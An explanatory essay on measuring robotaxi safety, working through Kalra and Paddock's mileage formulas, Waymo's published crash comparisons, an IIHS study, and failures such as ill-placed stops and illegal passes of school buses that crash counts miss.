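Driverless cars now travel far enough on public roads for researchers to count their crashes directly, although the distance needed depends on how severe the crashes are. Kalra and Paddock calculated these distances in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and about 1.3 million test miles.

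### How far without a death?

Let F be the probability of a death per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. If driverless cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they could still go a long way without a death by luck. The distance at which the chance of such luck falls to 5% comes from

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

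Measuring the death rate takes much longer. An estimate within 20% of the truth, again with 95% confidence, requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a car is 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

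Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, about ten times as far as those hundred cars would, but at that rate it would still need over 50 years to drive 11 billion miles. A larger improvement is easier to detect. A car with a death rate 80% below the human rate has a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

Fleet growth has also made some predictions out of date. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. Waymo now gives more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

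By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report, found one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off.

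With one death, the fleet needs to drive further. The expected number of deaths at the human rate, m, must now be large enough that one death or none would be surprising:

e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, so m = 4.74.

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this takes 435 million miles. A second death would raise it to 578 million.

The right human rate is also unclear. If two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death, but both cars were involved in a fatal crash. Waymo's car counts as involved in the motorcyclist's death even though he hit it, so a fairer benchmark would count every vehicle involved. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provides data for a rough version. It reports 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving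 in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the national death rate.

| Human benchmark | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of one or none | Chance of two or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per mile, whole country | 3.0 | 21% | 43% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes per mile, Waymo's areas | 6.0 | 2% | 6% |

If the fleet has had only one fatal crash, it appears safer than human drivers under the second benchmark, but the result under the first is inconclusive. One more death could change the conclusion. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

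### Crashes common enough to count

The evidence is much clearer for less severe crashes. In September 2026, Waymo compared the number of crashes its cars had in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect only the chance variation in Waymo's crashes and treat the human benchmark as exact.

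| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records, which miss many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the injury benchmark by 0.68. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 and the reduction 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for the other two categories, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

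The serious-injury figure is the most striking but is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only after a police report confirms the severity, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If two of those unknown cases later proved serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%, so a few missing reports wouldn't change the broad result.

The average reduction also conceals wide variation between types of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections where 404 were expected, a 96% reduction, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where 169 were expected, a 48% reduction. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. A city with little cross traffic and many abrupt stops could therefore see a much smaller benefit than the average, even if the cars drove the same way.

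### A check from the insurers' institute

Teoh and colleagues used a different method to compare Waymo with human drivers. Until June 2025, companies with driverless cars had to report even very minor collisions, so three researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. If no two of them agreed on a case, they discussed it until at least two did. They considered 22% of the incidents definitely or possibly worth reporting.

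This left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60–75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent (95% interval 68–89%). The reports on seven more crashes did not make clear whether anyone was hurt. There were no deaths, which is not surprising because at the human rate Waymo would have been involved in only about one fatal crash.

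The study is a better test of Waymo's method than of whether Waymo's results were due to chance, because the study's 50 million miles are part of the 271 million. Teoh and colleagues also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. But their results do not depend on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported, and they still found a large reduction.

In San Francisco, Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the one in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues did neither, and their area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's more recent crash rate in the city, 0.67, is still 47% below the lower benchmark, although the two figures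 cover different years and define crashes differently.

Some of the reduction in injuries is due to empty cars rather than to how they drive. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with people in the car. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. But empty cars can't explain why Waymo injures so few people outside its cars. In Waymo's data, crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than expected, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent.

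Data from longer distances has settled some questions that the earlier study could not. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes between Waymo cars and cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but the interval ran from 62% fewer to almost four times as many. Waymo's later data includes nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on the streets where they have operated, and good evidence that they have fewer serious ones. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can beat this average without being safe, and that how it compares with how well a person could drive is a different and equally legitimate question.

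### Why the miles do not simply add up

Adding up 271 million miles treats them as repeated trials of the same system, used in the same way, but Waymo has changed both the system and its use many times. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that it assumes the system and its use stay the same.

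A software update can make a fleet's past record a poor guide to how its cars drive now. Waymo's past rate is three serious crashes in 271 million miles. Suppose an update made such crashes ten times as common. The updated cars would then have about 2.2 serious crashes in their first 20 million miles, or five weeks of driving, with a 35% chance of one or none. The rate pooled over old and new miles would hardly change, and a developer watching only serious crashes could easily miss the problem.

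The same problem applies to new cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. Over the same distances, human drivers would be expected to have about ten such crashes in Los Angeles, between three and four in Austin, and about two in Atlanta. Having none is very unlikely to be luck in Los Angeles, but in Atlanta a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The IIHS study found a crash rate 3% above the human one in Austin, but that rate rests on only two Waymo crashes and is equally uninformative.

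The comparison also covers only surface streets. Speeds are higher on freeways and a stationary car is much more dangerous, so a good record on surface streets is limited evidence of safety on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, the federal data listed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so crash counts there would not have shown a need for the pause.

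The intervals are also valid only if crashes happen independently, but cars with the same software can make the same mistake. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle, and both cars wrongly predicted where it would go. Waymo responded with its first recall and updated the software of the whole fleet. Because the same fault caused both crashes in the same unusual situation, they provide less information about the crash rate than two unrelated crashes would. We can also learn very little from a crash rate per mile about events that stop a large part of a fleet at once, such as the San Francisco power cut and the stoppage in Wuhan.

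### What Tesla's record can show

Tesla also runs robotaxis in Austin, but there is too little public data for a similar comparison. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that, in the reports available by spring 2026, Tesla disclosed two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August onwards. Tesla removes almost all the important details before publication, so outsiders can't judge how the crashes happened.

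Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing the distance driven. Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers because other companies published little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to. Even exact mileage would not help much with so few crashes, because two crashes are consistent with a true expected number anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. These reports therefore can't show whether Tesla's robotaxis are considerably safer or considerably more dangerous than Waymo's.

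Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation. They also say their own method, reading each incident report, will become unsustainable as fleets grow. According to Infobae, IIHS president David Harkey has warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### When stopping is the mistake

Crash reports can show how a car fails as well as how often. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, another road user ran into it in some other way. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four crashes with the Waymo itself. These judgements rely largely on Waymo's own descriptions, and a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute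 to being hit.

When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just beyond an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past it, but a little over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV tried to go around it and hit a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain.

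Each part of this crash was fairly ordinary. Cars take wrong turns, and stopping is a sensible response when a car can't continue safely on a city street. The danger came from stopping just after a freeway entrance. More miles on city streets would mostly have confirmed that stopping works.

The crash also shows a limit of the statistics. To match police data, Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which another vehicle, person or object touches its car. Nothing touched the Waymo on US 101, so the crash would not count. The human benchmark also leaves out vehicles that nothing touched, so the two are consistent. But if robotaxis are more likely than people to cause trouble by stopping in the wrong place, the rule removes more of their failures than of human ones.

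Another car also stopped badly at the edge of its permitted area. In March 2026, a passenger in Miami wrote that construction had led a Waymo to the boundary of its service area, where it braked hard and blocked a highway entrance diagonally for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it. No crash followed, so this failure is absent from the injury statistics as well. Road construction is common in any large city, but this construction was unusual because it was at the edge of a boundary that only the robotaxi had to respect.

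Fixing one dangerous response can make another worse. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a robotaxi from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi stopped on top of her, then wrongly pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. In Arizona in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off.

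Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made their cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened in San Francisco, though there is no public evidence of this. In both cases, a person was under the car. The right action depended on exactly where that person was, so neither a simple rule to pull over nor one to stay put would have been right both times.

### School buses and children

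Other failures have involved situations familiar to every driver. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, because children may cross the road. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo changed its software, but the district said that five of these violations happened after Waymo told it about the changes. Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA in December. The district later reported more violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened an inquiry.

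Stopped school buses are common, and Waymo had driven for years in other cities that have them, so its recordings must have contained many. This makes the problem hard to explain by missing data alone. A car can encounter thousands of buses and still misjudge a particular arrangement of bus, lanes and lights. Koopman cites the district's failed attempt to help with the training, which also suggests that missing data was not the only cause.

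None of these violations injured a child, so they do not appear in the crash statistics. If one illegal pass in 10,000 hit a child, twenty passes would lead to 0.002 expected collisions, too few to detect in crash counts, even though each pass created a risk that the law forbids. The district found the problem because the violations themselves were frequent enough to count.

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, and that a human driver could not have slowed down as quickly. The child had minor injuries, and the safety board opened an investigation. The speed limit was 25, but a school zone with a limit of 15 began 40 feet away, according to Understanding AI. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier because of the children nearby.

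The two explanations lead to different measures of safety. Fast braking made the collision much less severe, if we start from the moment the child came into the car's path. If we start a few seconds earlier, the important decision was how fast to drive past a school at drop-off time, and comparing the car with a human driver only after the child entered its path would leave that out.

### What counts as an edge case?

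Companies often call failures of this kind edge cases, meaning situations at the margins of what a system normally handles. A federal letter of July 2026 rejected this description for emergency scenes. Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure rarity for one car or for a whole fleet. Suppose a car encounters an emergency scene once in 100,000 miles. A person who drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime, the average that Waymo uses, would encounter eight or nine. Waymo's fleet, which drives 4 million miles a week, would encounter 40 in that week.

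A low overall rate of injury crashes is a reasonable argument in the companies' favour, because it already includes crashes caused by edge cases, such as those at emergency scenes, as often as they have occurred. A fleet that handles a few unusual scenes badly can still prevent many more injuries than it causes. It would be a mistake to reject that benefit because the fleet's failures look strange to a human driver.

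But the overall rate covers only recorded harm. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may delay a rescue without touching anyone. According to Infobae, Koopman argues that dashboards of total crashes can serve as public relations material that plays down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. The total also reflects the current number of robotaxis, and harm can grow faster than the fleet because ten stopped cars may close a narrow street where one would only be a nuisance.

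Being more cautious around possible emergencies creates other risks. In one crash that Understanding AI reviewed, a Waymo stopped because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle, which may not have existed, and another car hit it from behind. A more sensitive detector will miss fewer fire engines but cause more unnecessary stops, so counting only the missed fire engines would overstate the benefit.

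A developer can use Kalra and Paddock's formula with encounters instead of miles for situations the fleet meets often. To show with 95% confidence that cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, they must meet about 3,000 stopped buses without a violation. If the cars meet one bus in every 10,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles, or less than two months at Waymo's current pace. One violation raises the number of buses needed to about 4,700. The count must restart after any update that could change how the cars behave around buses.
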